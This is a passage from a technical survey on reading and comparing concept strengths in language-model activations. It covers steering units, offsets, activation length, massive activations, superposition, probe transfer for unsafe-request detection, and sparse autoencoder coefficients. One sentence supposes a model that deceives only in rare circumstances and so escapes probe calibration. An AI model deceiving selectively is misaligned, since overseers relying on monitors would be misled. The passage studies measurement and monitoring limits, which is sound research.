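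The result of a comparison at a single dose can therefore depend on which dose is chosen. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the effect of steering on models in ordinary chat with its effect on the same models working as agents with tools. In all five cases that allowed the comparison, steering had a larger effect on the agent at some doses and a smaller effect at others. Pinto recommends measuring the whole dose-response curve in each setting and comparing the doses at which the curves reach their midpoints, while checking separately that the output is still coherent.

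### What counts as one unit

Slopes for concepts such as anger and formality are comparable only if their units of steering are comparable. Tan and colleagues used one copy of the steering vector as the unit, but vectors differ in length. *Genesis Steering* (2026) tested several vectors for refusal in the same model, with lengths from 2.8 to 5.9. The distance needed to flip the model's response to a typical prompt varied little between them, but the number of copies needed ranged from about 0.8 to 2.5, mainly because longer vectors needed fewer copies.

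Giving every vector length one solves this problem but doesn't settle how large a step should be. One option is a fixed fraction of the activation's length, which *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* shows is useful for comparing models. The raw vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation, depending on the size of the Qwen3 model. With raw units, a fixed layer and a simple measure of the effect, larger models seemed easier to steer, but correcting any one of these choices removed the trend. Within a single layer, though, using a fraction of activation length gives anger and formality steps of the same size, which again treats all directions as sharing one scale. Aparin and Gaintseva also point out that, even for one direction, the same coefficient can turn one token's activation further than another's, depending on where each starts.

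Another unit comes from the natural spread of readings along a direction. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, sets the size of each step to a chosen factor times the highest reading for that concept in a set of test texts. One could instead use the standard deviation of readings on ordinary text. The unit is then an extreme or typical amount for that direction, but it depends on the texts, as a standardised reading does.

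The third option is to choose steps that do equal damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker measure this damage, K, as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). They steer at six strengths, find the strength at which K reaches a fixed level, and compare the effects on the concepts there. They interpolate along √K rather than K, which makes sense because damage grows roughly with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a related measure. But Sadeghi and Becker warn that equal damage on neutral sentences need not mean equal damage on the task. Formality might also matter more than anger for predicting an encyclopaedia's next word, in which case this method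 would give formality the smaller step.

In the running example, suppose that each unit step along the anger direction raises the log-odds of an angry continuation by 0.10, and each unit step along the formality direction raises the log-odds of a formal continuation by 0.09. Suppose also that a step of 6 along the anger direction damages neutral text as much as a step of 3 along the formality direction.

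| Unit | Anger step | Formality step | Effect of anger | Effect of formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of activation length | 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| One standard deviation on ordinary text | 2 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Equal damage to neutral text | 6 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The choice of unit doesn't affect how much the letter's existing anger contributes to the model's behaviour. If the effects are linear, removing all 8 units of anger would lower the log-odds of an angry continuation by 0.8, and removing all 5 units of formality would lower the log-odds of a formal one by 0.45. Halving the unit would double the reading and halve the slope, so their product would stay the same. The choice of zero still matters. On ordinary text, anger readings average 6 and formality readings average 1. If we remove only the excess over these averages, the log-odds fall by 0.2 for anger and 0.36 for formality.

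### Intensity, judges and hidden states

One objection is that comparing probabilities shows which behaviour is more likely, not which is more intense. The judges may call a continuation angry if it contains one irritated remark, but formal only if it reads like a legal notice. A mildly annoyed letter could then have a 90% chance of an angry continuation while a very formal letter has a 60% chance of a formal one.

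One reply is that likelihood is often what people need to know, for example when deciding which drafts to check before sending them. Another is to replace yes-or-no labels with ratings. Wu and colleagues have a language model score how well each response expresses a concept, from 0 to 2, and one could fit the average score to the reading. But this works only if a score of 2 for anger means as much as a score of 2 for formality, so the problem of comparing strengths across concepts remains.

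Judges also differ from one another. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) mostly gave lower probabilities that a conversation was high-stakes than the labels from the judge, GPT-4o, implied, and the gap varied between datasets. This comparison doesn't show whether the probes were too low or the judge was too high. Outcomes such as the log-odds that Tan and colleagues measured don't require a judge. Using the same outcome for every concept, such as the chance that the landlord's staff pass the letter to a manager, would put anger and formality on the same scale, but it would measure how much each matters to the staff rather than how much of each the letter contains.

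The hardest cases are states that don't show in behaviour. If a model represents anger but never writes angrily, every label is "no" and the fitted probability is close to zero at every reading. States that show only occasionally cause a milder version of the problem. Sadeghi and Becker had models answer each question six times, once with the most likely answer and five times by random sampling, and looked for questions with no correct answer among the six. As they point out, if a model has a 5% chance of sampling the correct answer, all five samples will miss it 77% of the time. Many questions that the model can sometimes answer will therefore have the wrong label.

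More samples would help in that case. For some concepts, the labels need not come from the model's behaviour. Mishra and colleagues calibrated their probes against whether a medical answer was correct, which doesn't depend on what the model writes. A hidden emotion has no such independent label. Steering can show whether a larger amount of the direction would produce angry text, but not how much anger the unsteered model had. A strict defender of this view could reply that if a state would never affect behaviour under any conditions, its strength has no meaning. That reply doesn't cover a model that deceives only in rare circumstances. Its deception does affect behaviour, but the calibration texts may contain no examples of it.

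## How much of a raw reading is offset, activation length or a few large coordinates

The tenant's letter has readings of 8 for anger and 5 for formality. Whether we can compare them depends partly on how much of each number reflects the concept itself. A reading can also be high because the direction has a high offset, because the activation is long, or because a few very large entries of the activation dominate the sum. We can treat all readings as roughly sharing one scale if these effects are small in real models, but otherwise we need to correct the raw readings before comparing them.

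### The average activation as an offset

Hollowell measured how much the average activation contributes to readings in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each size comes as a base model, which continues text, and an instruction-tuned model, which has further training as an assistant. For each size, Hollowell took the tuned model's 171 emotion vectors, before any clean-up, and applied them to both models' activations on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues. Each reading was the cosine between an emotion vector and a dialogue's activation. Averaging each emotion's readings over the dialogues gave each model a profile of 171 numbers.

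The table shows the correlation between the profiles of the base and tuned models, first with raw activations and then after subtracting each model's average activation.

| Model size | Raw | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.9967 | 0.833 |
| 9B | 0.9993 | −0.121 |
| 27B | 0.9987 | 0.954 |

From the raw figures, one would conclude that each pair of models ranks the emotions almost identically. But a short calculation shows why such agreement is nearly automatic. Let uᵢ be the activation for dialogue i, rescaled to length one, and let v̂ be an emotion vector of length one. The average reading is

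average of (v̂ · uᵢ) = v̂ · ū

where ū is the average of the 500 rescaled activations. The whole profile therefore depends on a single vector. Hollowell found that ū has a length of about 0.94. It would be 1 if every dialogue's activation pointed the same way, and close to 0 if they pointed in unrelated directions. The square of this length, about 0.88, is the average cosine between two dialogues, even though the dialogues cover 100 different topics. This common direction is the source of the offsets.

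A small example shows how the raw and centred correlations can differ so much. Suppose the common direction gives calm, sad and angry readings of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in both models. The rest of the activation adds 0.001, 0 and −0.001 in the base model, and −0.001, 0 and 0.001 in the tuned model. The raw readings of the two models then have a correlation of 1, while the contributions from the rest of the activation have a correlation of −1.

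Subtracting the average activation makes the projections on each emotion vector average exactly zero over the 500 dialogues. The cosines have a nonzero average only because each one divides a projection by a different length. Centring shrank the length of ū from about 0.94 to about 0.02, so the centred profiles describe a very small remainder. The figure of −0.121 is therefore weak evidence that the two 9B models respond to emotions differently, but it does show that the raw agreement of 0.9993 came almost entirely from the average activation.

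This makes an offset a more plausible explanation for why the "loving" vector was active on all twelve prompts that Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude. It doesn't settle the question, because they cleaned their vectors and read a single token per prompt. A shared average could also account for much of the 0.83 correlation they found between Claude's emotion profiles on neutral prompts before and after post-training.

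Offsets can also change during training. Hollowell subtracted each base model's raw profile from the tuned model's to see which emotion readings tuning had raised or lowered on neutral text. In the 27B model, the readings that fell most included "nostalgic", "regretful" and "guilty", and those that rose most included "resigned", "docile" and "nervous". The changes in the 2B and 9B models correlated at 0.54, but the 27B changes correlated with theirs at only 0.23 and 0.17.

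Hollowell tested whether the 27B changes would appear on other text by predicting that five of the lowered readings would also drop in twelve new scenarios. All five dropped, but the combined result for the three main emotions had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so Hollowell counted the prediction as unconfirmed. Only two emotions were among the ten most lowered on both sets of texts. A change in readings on neutral text therefore poorly predicts which emotions will change most on other text.

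### Where zero falls

Because of offsets, a reading of zero doesn't mean that a concept is absent. This matters for interventions that set readings to zero. A common one, directional ablation, removes the part of the activation that lies along a concept direction:

h′ = h − (v̂ · h)v̂

In the running example, readings on ordinary text average 6 for anger and 1 for formality, so ablation lowers a typical anger reading by 3 standard deviations and a typical formality reading by only 0.4 standard deviations. If a direction's readings averaged −6, ablation would raise a typical reading and might push the model towards the concept the engineer wanted to remove.

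Trained probes have a natural zero, the score at which the estimated probability of the concept is 50%, but it doesn't always hold for other texts. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. With a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes for the four base models caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. The toxic OR-Bench prompts had lower scores than the unsafe XSTest prompts, so scores from the two sets aren't directly comparable.

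The zero can also shift when developers retrain a model. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to a distilled successor, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model on text from a stronger reasoning model. On the OR-Bench prompts, the AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, so the probes still ranked toxic prompts above benign ones about as well as before. But at a threshold of zero, they flagged 29–42% of benign, alarming-sounding prompts in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones.

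### Activation length

Anything that lengthens the activation increases the size of every projection. Activations tend to grow with depth because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. In Hollowell's earlier study, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, the average length in the 27B base model rose from about 940 at the first layer to 19,400 two-thirds of the way through and 42,900 at the last. If the cosine stayed at 0.1, the reading would rise from 94 to 4,290 because of length alone.

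This growth mostly doesn't reach the model's own layers, because the activation is normalised before each one. RMSNorm rescales every d-dimensional activation to a length of √d, before any learned gains. In 4,096 dimensions that length is 64, so the letter's readings become 6.4 for anger and 4 for formality. Length still matters in one way, because whatever later layers add to a long activation changes it proportionally less.

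Aparin and Gaintseva found that dividing out the activation length loses little information about whether a concept is present. They trained probes on one truthfulness dataset, one toxicity dataset and two sentiment datasets. The table gives their toxicity results. It also shows how much activation length varied between prompts, as the standard deviation divided by the average. The length figures are for the last token of each prompt, at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model, and are averaged over ten collections of text.

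| Model | Variation in length | Accuracy, raw activations | Accuracy, rescaled to length one | Accuracy, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 83.9% | 84.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
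| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 54.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |

Rescaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes given only the activation length were right 45% to 58% of the time.

The Gemma model is the most informative case because its activation lengths vary a great deal, and rescaling them still made little difference to the probes. In the Llama and Qwen models, lengths vary so little that rescaling hardly changes the activations, so it could hardly have hurt the probes. The evidence from Gemma would be stronger if its probes had been more accurate than 58% to 75%. The experiment also tested only whether a concept was present. A furious text could still have a longer activation than a mildly annoyed one at the same angle, and these probes would not have revealed it.

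Length does matter for steering. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations towards a concept direction until the cosine between them reached a chosen value, then changed only the activations' length. At a cosine of 0.7, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 152 times its normal value with the original length and 84 times with activations 20% longer. At a cosine of 0.3, length made almost no difference to perplexity. The effect on the target concept varied by less than 2.5 percentage points across lengths. Lengthening activations therefore seems to reduce the damage from strong steering rather than increase the effect on the concept.

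If activation lengths vary by 8%, an anger reading of 8 would typically range from about 7.4 to 8.6 with no change in angle. With Gemma's 53%, it would range from about 4 to 12. Ranking texts by raw projections is therefore much riskier in Gemma. Cosines avoid this problem because they don't depend on activation length.

It also matters which tokens researchers read. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token can have a far longer activation than the others because it serves as an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention whatever the text is about. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all the tokens of a prompt, the variation in length rose from about 7% to 479% in the larger Qwen model. Suppose 199 of a letter's 200 tokens have anger readings of 8, while the first has a length of 8,000 and a cosine of 0.05, and so a reading of 400. That one token raises the average reading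 from 8 to about 10. Averaging cosines instead would leave the result at almost exactly 0.1. Sofroniew and colleagues avoid the problem by starting at the 50th token.

Some ordinary tokens also produce extreme readings on many directions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* searched 25.1 million tokens of natural text for the highest reading on each emotion vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest reading was on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Many of the numerals were in placeholders for people's names, such as "NAME_1". Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same numeral in the same document.

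Part of this has nothing to do with emotion. About half of the top 20 peaks for each vector were on such tokens, compared with 66% for random directions. The surrounding passages usually did suit the emotion, so a text's highest reading can still help detect a concept, as Goldberg and colleagues found. But a comparison of two emotions at a single peak token may reflect the token more than either emotion.

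The length of the concept vector can also distort readings if researchers don't divide it out. In Hollowell's earlier study, the lengths of the 171 emotion vectors correlated at 0.41 with their positions on the pleasantness axis. "Troubled", "upset" and "bitter" had some of the shortest vectors, while "playful", "kind" and "hysterical" had some of the longest. Without rescaling, a text at the same angle to "playful" and "troubled" would have a higher reading for "playful". Hollowell treats vector length as scale, not as a sign of how intense an emotion is.

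Differences in scale between models can even change which direction researchers find. Sadeghi and Becker built their series of directions from the difference in means Δμ and the within-class covariance matrix Σ, using the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference in means, and a small λ corrects more fully for variation within each class. Because the average variances in their Llama and Gemma models differ so much (about 0.01 against 4,000 to 7,000), setting λ to 1 would add 100 times the average variance in Llama and less than a thousandth of it in Gemma. The same setting would give something close to a difference in means in one model and an almost fully corrected direction in the other. To avoid this, Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of each model's own average variance. Engineers who train probes on unscaled activations face the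 same problem when they reuse a penalty setting.

### A few large coordinates

In many language models, a few entries of the activation, which researchers call massive activations, are far larger than the rest and appear at the same positions from text to text. A dot product sums the contributions of all the entries, so one massive activation can supply most of a reading.

The letter's activation has a length of 80. Suppose one of its entries is 60, which leaves a length of about 53 for the thousands of others. If the anger direction has a weight of 0.1 on that entry and the formality direction has a weight of 0.02, the entry contributes 6 of the 8 units of anger and 1.2 of the 5 units of formality. Centring removes these contributions if the entry is close to 60 on every text, because they are then part of each direction's offset. If the entry changes from text to text for reasons unrelated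 to anger, the variation remains after centring and makes the readings noisier.

Hollowell traced the disagreement between the two 9B Gemma models to entries of the second kind. The entries that varied most across the neutral dialogues affected the centred correlation between the base and tuned profiles as follows.

| Entries left out | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | −0.12 |
| The one with the highest variance | 0.77 |
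| The two with the highest variance | 0.92 |
| The 21 with the highest variance in either model | 0.96 |

Leaving out 21 random entries never had a similar effect in 200 attempts, so two entries out of several thousand account for most of the difference between apparent disagreement and strong agreement.

Large entries can also make it hard to tell whether two directions are the same. Tsatsos compared each base model's safety direction, which points from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, with those of its successors. Tsatsos ran the comparison eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. For the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family, the cosine between raw directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 (angles of about 51° to 8°). Tsatsos attributes the instability to a few very large entries and doesn't interpret the raw cosines. One of the eight runs also used the model's last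 layer instead of a middle one, which may explain part of the range.

For example, suppose two directions are orthogonal except in one large entry, and the rest of each vector has length 1. If the large entry is 3 in both, their cosine is 0.9. If it is 0.5 in both, the cosine is 0.2, and if it is 3 in one and −3 in the other, the cosine is −0.9. When the directions are estimated from a few hundred prompts, leaving some out could easily change the large entry by this much.

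Dividing each entry by its standard deviation in the base model gave much steadier results. The safety direction then turned by 30° to 35° in the distilled models and by 17° to 34° in the instruction-tuned ones. Using each model's own standard deviations changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers Tsatsos used.

Even these steadier angles predicted poorly whether a probe would still work. When Tsatsos applied the base models' probes to the successors, their AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027. If probes lost accuracy only because the safety direction had turned by an angle θ, and the two classes were equally spread in every direction, each probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. For the distilled models, that fraction would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. This is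 probably because a probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, and much of the turn may have been in directions that don't affect its score.

Routinely deleting large entries would be a mistake, because they can carry part of the structure that researchers want to measure. In the 27B Gemma models, entry 4140 is much larger than the others. When Hollowell compared activations calculated at two levels of numerical precision, this entry accounted for 97.6% of the difference in the worst case. But it accounted for only 13.8% of another change, a shift in the similarities between emotion vectors in the base model's last few layers. Leaving it out made the last layer match earlier ones even less, as did leaving out the 10 or 100 entries that had changed most.

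### Gains in the final normalisation

The learned gains in a normalisation step can also make some entries more important than others. After its last layer, Gemma 2 normalises the activation, applies these gains and compares the result with the output vector of every token in its vocabulary. In the 27B base model, these gains reach about 82.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* tested how the final normalisation's gains affect emotion vectors from layer 31 of 46. Multiplying a vector by the output vectors shows which tokens it promotes. Without the final normalisation, the "angry" vector promoted "anger", "rage" and "angrily", and the "guilty" vector's top token was "guilt". With the normalisation, the tokens for "angry" were still clear and those for "calm" arguably improved. But "guilt" dropped out of the top five for "guilty", and the lists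 for "sad" and "afraid" contained more fragments with no clear connection to the emotion.

The gains can greatly change a vector's direction. For example, gains of 1 and 80 turn (3, 1) into (3, 80), which has a cosine of only 0.35 with the original. Hollowell argues that normalisation suits real activations but not differences in means. The ordinary variation in a real activation limits the effect of the gains, but taking a difference in means subtracts that variation.

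The model uses the gains every time it chooses a word, so they aren't an error in the model. The trouble may come partly from applying them to a vector from layer 31, which would normally pass through 14 more layers first. Readings taken before and after the gains are different quantities, even for the same text and concept, and software can switch between them without warning. Hollowell notes that TransformerLens, a widely used tool for studying language models, merges the final normalisation into the output weights by default, so the same line of code can include the gains or leave them out, depending on how the model was loaded.

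### Which raw comparisons survive

Ranking texts along one direction is the comparison least affected by these problems, because the offset cancels and cosines remove differences in activation length. Large coordinates can still add noise, but Tsatsos's probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on kinds of XSTest prompt held out of training. The texts should be of the same type, with readings from the same layer and token positions. We can then say with some confidence that one complaint letter is angrier than another, but we have less reason to trust a comparison between a letter and a chat message.

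Ranking two concepts on one text is much less reliable. Activation length cancels exactly, but offsets and large coordinates affect each direction differently, so a raw ranking is reliable only if the gap between the readings is larger than these effects. The gaps seem to have been large enough in most cases on Sofroniew and colleagues' twelve emotional prompts, with vectors from a single procedure. Hollowell's results suggest that on neutral text, the ranking of emotions mostly reflects the average activation. The gap of 3 between the letter's anger and formality readings is smaller than the difference of 5 between their offsets, so the raw readings don't show that the letter is more angry than formal.

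Subtracting the offsets would align the directions' zero points, but their units would still differ. Hollowell's earlier study compared each emotion's readings on its own stories with its readings on natural text. The typical "playful" story was 3.86 standard deviations above the natural-text average, while typical "troubled", "upset" and "hurt" stories were less than 1.2 above it. A text about one standard deviation above average on both "playful" and "troubled" would therefore score nearly as high on "troubled" as a typical troubled story, but only about a quarter as far above average on "playful" as a typical playful story. These figures come from the stories that produced the vectors, so they may overstate how well each emotion stands out in other text.

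The same problem limits comparisons of change. If the tenant's original and rewritten letters have activations of similar length, we can tell from the raw readings that anger fell and formality rose, but not which changed more.

Raw readings from different layers or unrelated models can't be compared, because the offset, the activation length and the large coordinates can differ. The ranking of texts by their readings can still carry over between closely related models, as it did from Tsatsos's base models to their successors, but a threshold set on one model may flag far more texts on the next.

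## Whether overlapping directions let a reading recover a concept's strength

Suppose the anger and formality directions have no offset, the tenant's letter still has readings of 8 and 5, and neither activation length nor a few large coordinates distort those readings. The anger reading can still be too high or too low, because every other concept whose direction overlaps with the anger direction contributes to it. Whether we can remove these contributions depends mainly on how many concepts the network stores and how many of them are present in the same text.

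### Superposition

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model probably has to represent far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks store the extra concepts along directions that are nearly at right angles. The number of such directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. This arrangement, which the paper calls superposition, causes interference. When one feature (the paper's word for a concept that the network represents) is active, others seem slightly active too.

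Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions with little interference because they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how much of this applies to real networks.

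### How overlap changes a reading

If each concept i has a strength xᵢ and a direction dᵢ of length one, the activation is

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ

Projecting h onto direction j multiplies every term by dⱼ. Since dⱼ · dⱼ = 1, the result is

reading on j = xⱼ + Σ xᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ), summing over every i other than j

The first term is the strength we want, and the sum is interference. The overlap dᵢ · dⱼ is the cosine between the two directions. A positive overlap raises the reading, and a negative one lowers it.

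Suppose the tenant's letter is less angry than it looks but full of distress. The directions for anger and distress overlap by 0.6, and formality is at right angles to both.

| Concept | True strength | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2 | 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 |
| Distress | 10 | 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 11.2 |
| Formality | 5 | 5 |

The letter is more formal than angry, but the readings of 8 and 5 put anger ahead.

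We can undo this if we know all the overlaps. Put them in a matrix G, with ones on the diagonal. The readings are then p = Gx, so the strengths are x = G⁻¹p. For anger and distress this gives

anger = (8 − 0.6 × 11.2) / (1 − 0.6²) = 1.28 / 0.64 = 2

distress = (11.2 − 0.6 × 8) / (1 − 0.6²) = 6.4 / 0.64 = 10

The correction magnifies errors in the readings. An error of 0.5 in the anger reading changes the estimated anger by 0.5/0.64, or about 0.8, and would change it by about 5 if the overlap were 0.95. The correction also works only for concepts in the matrix. Someone who has directions for anger and formality but not for distress would find an overlap of zero, make no correction and still report 8 against 5.

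### More concepts than dimensions

With more concepts than dimensions, the matrix G has no inverse, which is how Elhage and colleagues formally define superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, at 120° to each other. Equal amounts of the three cancel out, so strengths of 3, 1 and 1 produce the same activation as 2, 0 and 0. The activation alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the first concept has a strength of 3 or 2.

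We can recover the strengths if we know that few concepts are active. If at most one of the three can be active, only strengths of 2, 0 and 0 fit the readings of 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negative readings with zero gives this answer, but the same rule gives the wrong answer for a text whose strengths are 3, 1 and 1.

Rarity doesn't improve plain linear readings in the same way. Shi and colleagues consider two yes-or-no features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The best linear reading accounts for only half the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. Replacing negative values with zero raises this to about 99% if each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs. A poor linear reading is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing from the activation.

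Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turn this difference into a general result. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one:

- A network represents concepts linearly if its activation is a sum of one "representation vector" per concept, each multiplied by the concept's strength.
- Its concepts are linearly accessible if each also has a "probe vector" whose dot product with the activation is always within a small error of the concept's strength.

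An activation can contain enough information to recover the concepts' strengths even when fixed probes can't read them accurately. Suppose a network stores m concepts, at most k of which are active in any text. If we can search for the small set of concepts that explains the activation, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. With one fixed probe vector per concept, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Ignoring logarithmic factors, going from 10 active concepts to 100 requires about ten times as many dimensions for the search and about a hundred times as many for the probes.

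The number of dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of the total number of concepts, so a layer can store exponentially many concepts and still make them all linearly readable, provided that few are active at once. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe doesn't lower the requirement much. This is compatible with the example of two features in one dimension, because Garg and colleagues require the probes to work on every combination of k concepts, including the rare ones where the simple rule fails.

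### The direction that reads a concept

Garg and colleagues also show that representation vectors don't have to be at right angles to each other. Each concept's probe vector only needs to be nearly at right angles to the other concepts' representation vectors. In one of their constructions, all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction, but every concept is still readable.

In the tenant's letter, the matching probe vector for anger is

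b = (d₁ − 0.6d₂) / 0.64

where d₁ is the anger direction and d₂ the distress direction. It is at right angles to distress, and its reading on the letter is (8 − 0.6 × 11.2)/0.64 = 2, the true strength. Its length is 1.25, so someone who rescaled it to length one would get 1.6 instead. Rescaling every probe vector to length one can therefore put readings on different units even when the representation vectors all have length one.

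This affects the choice between the two ways of learning a direction. Projecting onto a difference in means uses a representation vector as if it were a probe vector. If the angry examples express more distress than the calm ones, the difference in means will tilt further towards distress. Training can make a probe insensitive to distress, but only if its examples include texts that express distress without anger.

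Shi and colleagues count directions as identified if they are correct up to order, sign and scale, so even a perfect set of directions would not determine the concepts' units. Inverting the overlap matrix therefore gives comparable strengths only if those units are already equal.

### How large the interference is

The requirements of Garg and colleagues cover the worst combination of concepts, but interference on a typical text may be much smaller. If directions were random, two of them in 4,096 dimensions would typically overlap by about 1/64, as noted earlier. Suppose that 100 other concepts are present in a text, each with a strength of 5. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of

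√100 × 5 × 1/64 ≈ 0.8

With this much interference on both readings, two concepts whose strengths differ by 3 would appear in the wrong order about once in 300 cases, and two whose strengths differ by 1 would do so about 18% of the time. If 1,000 other concepts were present instead of 100, the standard deviation of the interference would rise to about 2.5.

Arranging the directions better than at random would hardly reduce interference. Shi and colleagues give n(n − m)/m as a lower limit on the total squared overlap between n directions in m dimensions. For 40,960 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, this implies that 100 active concepts of strength 5 cause interference of at least 0.74 on average, compared with 0.78 for random directions.

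Interference of 0.8 is small next to a strength of 5, but any given concept is absent from most texts, and its reading fluctuates by 0.8 in those texts too. Shi and colleagues' limits imply that if the 40,960 concepts vary independently and by equal amounts, linear readings can explain at most 10% of the variance in their strengths on average. A reading can therefore show fairly reliably that a concept is strongly present but still be a poor guide to its strength across all texts.

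Related concepts are a bigger problem because their overlaps are not random. A bound that Garg and colleagues use implies that fewer than three in a billion pairs of random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an overlap stronger than 0.1, positive or negative. An overlap of 0.6 between anger and distress would therefore have to come from training or from the example texts.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) explain why training might produce such overlaps. They trained small autoencoders to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, limited to the 10,000 most frequent words after removing stop words such as common prepositions. Each word is a known feature, and the passages give the features realistic correlations. The networks placed words that often appear together along overlapping directions, so that "December"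 helps to reconstruct "Christmas". Words also formed clusters by meaning. These clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when training penalised large weights, as it usually does for language models.

In an ideal case, where the words' correlations fit entirely within the available dimensions, the interference on a word equals

(1 − ‖w‖²) × strength

where w is the word's vector, which need not have length one. If ‖w‖² is 0.3, then 70% of the reconstructed strength of "Christmas" comes from other words. Prieto and colleagues call this interference constructive because it agrees with the signal.

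Such overlap improves a reading for texts that follow the usual correlations, since "December" is evidence of "Christmas". It doesn't help with unusual texts, such as a distressed letter with little anger, and those may be the texts on which we most need separate readings. The overlap also inflates the readings of concepts that have many relatives. If ten concepts related to anger each have a strength of 5 and an overlap of 0.3 with it, they add 15 to the anger reading. Ten unrelated concepts of the same strength together typically add or subtract about 0.25. Formality probably has fewer close relatives, so it would look weak next to anger even in a text where the two are equally strong.

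This kind of overlap would help explain why most of Hollowell's joy vectors peaked on the same numeral. Correcting for the overlap requires directions for all the important related concepts, and nobody has a complete list of those concepts.

### Sparse autoencoder coefficients

A sparse autoencoder seems to solve the problem of overlapping directions, because it learns its own set of directions, called a dictionary, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. If the dictionary has a direction for distress, the anger coefficient no longer has to account for distress. Researchers call each direction, together with its coefficient, a latent.

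The classic design computes its coefficients with a linear map followed by a ReLU, as Shi and colleagues point out, instead of searching for the best combination of a few latents. It therefore belongs to the same class as the ReLU probes that Garg and colleagues studied, and has similar limits.

Another problem is shrinkage, in which a penalty on the coefficients makes them too small. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured it in a toy network that stores 22 known features in eight dimensions. Bal kept each autoencoder's choice of active latents fixed and adjusted only their coefficients to best reconstruct 5,000 new activations. For the design with a size penalty, the coefficients rose by 22.5% on average and the squared error fell by 91%. Bal warns against ranking features by coefficients from this design.

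For a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients instead of penalising their size, the same adjustment changed the average coefficient by only 0.05%. It still reduced the squared error by 65%, so some coefficients must have been too high and others too low. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes gated autoencoders, which use one computation to choose the active latents and another, free of the penalty, to set their coefficients. To check for shrinkage, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the total size of the reconstructed activation's entries by that of the original. A ratio of 1 means the total has not shrunk, but the coefficient for anger could still be too high and the one for formality too low.

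A coefficient can also be zero when the concept is present. In Bal's best autoencoder, all 22 features had a latent with a closely matching direction, but two of them never activated their latent in 500 inputs that contained them, despite cosines above 0.999. Each of these two features was half of a pair with opposite directions, and the dictionary had only one latent for each pair. Since coefficients can't be negative, that latent responded only to the other feature in the pair. Bal found a similar case in a published autoencoder for GPT-2, where 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent and one of the 7 never activated it. That sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is.

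### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

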